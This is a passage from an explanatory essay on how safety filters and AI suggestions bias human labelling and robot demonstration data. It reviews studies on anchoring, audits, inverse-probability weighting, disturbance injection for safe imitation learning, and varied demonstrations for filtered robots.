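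*Who Should Verify?* (2026) stores the answers from before and after review to count how many changes corrected an error and how many spoiled a correct figure. Its reviewers were three versions of a language model checking tables, so the counts don't measure how human labelers perform, but a project could count its labelers' changes in the same way.

A cheaper approach is to show the suggestion at once and log the edits. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted 24.2% of the machine's segments unchanged and deleted none. They edited most of the segments, but according to the paper, they may have been adjusting details within a structure the machine had chosen. To learn what people would have marked on an empty timeline, a project needs labels made without seeing the suggestions.

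The language-learning company Duolingo has used the blind-first order in ordinary work. In *WhoSaidIt*, by Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), labelers saw model output only after deciding for themselves what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, for instance that she is a vegetarian. The team introduced this order because of the anchoring that Choi and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues had found, but didn't compare it with any other. The project therefore shows that the procedure is practical, but not how much anchoring it prevented.

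The model's answers were still useful. In Duolingo's older labels, a "yes" was nearly always right, but for most categories people had missed a large share of the sentences that should have been marked "yes". The model found some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

### Auditing what nobody flagged

Projects tend to check the items that a tool or a person has flagged, so they learn little about the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 submissions, the classifier let through 9,340 items, of which 40 were unacceptable. If somebody checks a random one in 20 of the allowed items, the sample of 467 will contain about two unacceptable ones on average. Multiplying two by 20 gives the correct estimate of 40. But with such small numbers, the sample could easily contain none or five, which would give an estimate of 0 or 100. To estimate rare mistakes reliably,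 a project needs a large audit or the combined results of several smaller ones.

Auditors should not know the original label or whether the item was flagged. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research in which fingerprint examiners who had judged that two prints matched often reversed that decision after hearing about a mistaken match in a previous evaluation. The effect is probably strongest for ambiguous items, which are the ones a project most needs to audit.

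Gao and colleagues combined random audits with a targeted review of cases where the labeler and the model disagreed. If the evidence was unclear, a senior expert kept the labeler's answer. This rule suits a project where labelers may adapt to the tools, because it makes giving an unusual answer less risky for them.

Auditors who find disagreement should also check whether the question is at fault. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* demonstrates this on a synthetic dataset with three reviewers. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Penalising people for their answers to the second question would mostly teach them to guess.

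### Disputing a rule without losing pay

At Duolingo, labelers could flag borderline cases for the team to discuss. Cases that kept recurring led to clearer written rules, for example on how to label "I was vegetarian 10 years ago". Flagging therefore changed the rules for everyone, unlike an ordinary appeal about a single item.

A paid labeler whose score depends on agreement needs more protection than a flag button gives. She could, for example, answer twice about the coffee, with "reject" under the current rule and "acceptable" as her own opinion. Only the first answer would count towards her score. Someone other than her usual reviewer would read the disputes, and she would receive her normal pay for the time. The form should make objecting as quick as agreeing, unlike in the emissions experiment, where people had to type their corrections.

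No study discussed here has tested such a channel. It could fail if labelers don't believe that disputes are harmless. A few might also dispute every difficult item to avoid being scored on it, but counting their rule-based answer as usual, even on disputed items, would remove most of that incentive.

### Counting rare recordings more than once

The audit counted each sampled item 20 times because each item had a one-in-20 chance of being selected. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A recording that had probability p of entering the dataset gets the weight 1/p.

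Suppose operators make 100 pours up to 80% and 50 fuller ones. The project keeps all of the first kind, but to save reviewers' time it keeps a random one in five of the second. The dataset then contains 110 recordings, and only 10 of them, or 9%, show a fuller cup. Counting each of those 10 five times restores the original 50 out of 150, or 33%. The same weights can go into the training formula for imitation:

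maximise Σ (1/pᵢ) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The calculation works only if the project knows each recording's chance of being kept and selects recordings at random according to those chances. If reviewers kept the 10 neatest pours instead of a random 10, the weights would make those pours stand in for the messier ones that were removed. Very small probabilities also magnify mistakes, because a recording with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times, including any errors in it.

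Weighting fails completely when the probability is zero. If no operator ever pours above 80%, there is no recording to weight, and 1/p is undefined. Giving extra weight to the pours at 80% would only make the robot more certain to stop there. The selective labels problem leaves the same gap in records of bail and loans. The project has to collect new data, for example by running sessions with a looser filter so that fuller pours have some chance of appearing.

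### Recording near danger on purpose

Another way is to push the machine towards danger while the expert is controlling it. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, introduced a method that adds a disturbance d to the expert's action:

executed action = expert's action + d

A program calculates which direction would bring the robot closest to failure and pushes it that way with a random strength, up to a fixed limit. The dataset stores only the expert's commanded action, which is the correction the robot needs to learn. In the filtered cup example, storing commanded actions was a mistake because they led towards the laptop.

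*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) extends the idea to more complicated robots with a method called MPC-SafeGIL. It finds harmful pushes by simulating many possible futures, so it doesn't need equations for how the robot moves. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision or, for the aircraft, off the runway. The figures in brackets give the strongest allowed push as a share of the expert's full control.

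| Simulated task | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, SAFE-GIL | 19% (0.2) | 11% (0.4) | 7% (0.6) |
| Taxiing aircraft, SAFE-GIL | 66% (0.1) | 63% (0.3) | 11% (0.5) |
| Four-legged robot, MPC-SafeGIL | 37% (0.3) | 34% (0.5) | 19% (0.7) |

Stronger pushes helped throughout this range, but both papers warn that beyond some point they make the result worse, because they leave the expert too little control. If the push can use up a share δ of full control, then in the worst case the expert has only 1 − δ left for steering away, which is 30% at δ = 0.7 and nothing at δ = 1. The robot then ends up in situations from which no expert could recover, and it learns little from the recordings. Neither table includes pushes strong enough to show where that point is, and it will differ between machines. Even before that point, the wheeled robot's safe runs became about 6%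 worse by the expert's own measure. Ciftci and colleagues found the best balance at 20–30% of full control.

Programs gave nearly all of these demonstrations, including every one in Qiu and colleagues' work. The exception is an experiment by Ciftci and colleagues, in which a person flew a small drone between cylinders with a game controller. Drones trained on flights disturbed by pushes had no collisions on any of four courses, while those trained on ordinary flights crashed in 20% to 80% of attempts. The experiment included only five attempts per course, and Ciftci and colleagues do not report whether the pilot flew differently because of the pushes. A person who expects to be pushed towards an obstacle might well give it more room.

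The method does supply examples of recovery near obstacles, which cautious demonstrations lack. In Qiu and colleagues' tests with a real drone, the ordinary policy would back away from an obstacle and then keep flying backwards, even when a gap opened in front of it. Its training data contained very little backward flight. The MPC-SafeGIL policy backed away, turned and flew through the gap. It completed 9 of 12 runs, against 3 for the ordinary policy.

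However, the pushes would not correct a boundary that is too tight. If a push moves the cup to 8 cm from the laptop, an operator who thinks the limit is 13 cm will pull it back, and the robot will learn to retreat from a safe position. Ciftci and colleagues also suggest adding a safety filter to catch what the expert can't handle. That would make the recordings safer but bring back the tool whose influence the project was trying to escape.

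People can record recoveries without waiting for a push. In *RaC* (2025), an operator takes over when a robot gets into trouble, brings it back to a familiar position and then continues the task, so every recovery comes with an example of what to do next. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) resets a simulator to the moment of a recorded failure and has a person finish the task from there. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people stage recoveries with their own hands and film them from their own viewpoint. This yielded over ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as controlling a robot. All three methods would put back into the data the second grasps that a strict quality rule removes.

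### Preparing a robot for its filter

A filter can also cause failures after training, when it pushes the robot somewhere no demonstration covers. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this with InteR-VLA, a method for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots from camera images and written instructions. The method keeps the filter on the trained robot and changes only the demonstrations.

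Its argument concerns coverage. Let p₀ describe how often ordinary demonstrations visit each situation, pₙ how often some new demonstrations do, and p_S how often the robot will visit it with the filter on. The distance between two such distributions is the sum of their differences over all situations. The proposition states that if pₙ is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then adding any share β of new demonstrations brings the whole dataset closer to p_S:

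distance(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) × distance(p₀, p_S) + β × distance(pₙ, p_S)

Suppose ordinary demonstrations always take the direct path, while the filtered robot will go direct 20% of the time, left 40% and right 40%. The distance between them is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6. New demonstrations that go direct 40% of the time and to each side 30% are 0.4 away from the robot's behaviour. If they make up three-quarters of the dataset, the mixture's distance is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.7.

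The mathematics is sound, but better coverage makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. Nobody knows p_S while collecting the data, so a team has to guess which new demonstrations will qualify. Retraining the robot also changes where it goes, which changes p_S.

The experiments are more persuasive. People controlled a robot arm to record 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task, then 150 more of one of three kinds. In the ordinary set, obstacles stood near the direct path but didn't block it. In the varied set, there were no obstacles, and the operators took curved paths or kept to the left or right. In the avoidance set, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the operators went over it or around either side. The researchers then tested two models with an obstacle on the direct path. The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision, in 20 attempts each.

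| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Closing a drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Closing a drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but with ordinary demonstrations the robot usually got lost afterwards. The number of demonstrations was the same in each column, so the improvement came from their variety. The new demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of attempts at the sponge task, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

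The operators worked without a filter, so the study doesn't show how they would have adapted to one. But it suggests asking operators for several different paths as an easy precaution, because people who fear the same filter may otherwise all choose the same path.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Experience with people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing commands, skips and drafts | Common for commands, but untested as a way to find hidden margins | Surveillance |
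| Changing a guard at random | Tested on drivers and in simulators, but not to measure paid operators' margins | Accidents when protection is reduced |
| Blind label before the verdict | Tested on 19 radiologists and used at Duolingo | An extra step for each item |
| Random audits and flags that can change a rule | Used at Duolingo without a comparison group | Reviewers' time |
| Disputes that can't affect pay or score | A proposal | Time spent on weak objections |
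| Pushes towards danger | One drone experiment with a human pilot | Damage and harder work for the expert |
| Varied paths | People recorded them without a filter | More planning for each task |

Using a simulator, a dummy laptop or a cup of cold water removes most of the harm from a robot test. But with text, someone has to read the harmful items that a loosened filter lets through, and people who audit allowed items have to read some harmful ones too. A project should let people refuse this work without losing other work.

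Detailed logs can create the caution they are meant to detect, as Festic and colleagues' experiment on surveillance suggests. A labeler who knows that the project stores her first answer may stop revising it to avoid looking indecisive, and an operator may tidy her commands if her manager can see them. Keeping these records from anyone who decides on pay would help, provided the workers have reason to believe that the records are kept separate.

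People may also respond to the test itself. An operator who hears that today's filter is looser may fill the cups higher because she thinks the researchers want her to. A project could tell everyone at the start that settings will vary, avoid saying what it expects, and run the test for several weeks. If she still pours to 90% in the fourth week, when the novelty has worn off, it is more likely that the old filter had been limiting how high she poured.
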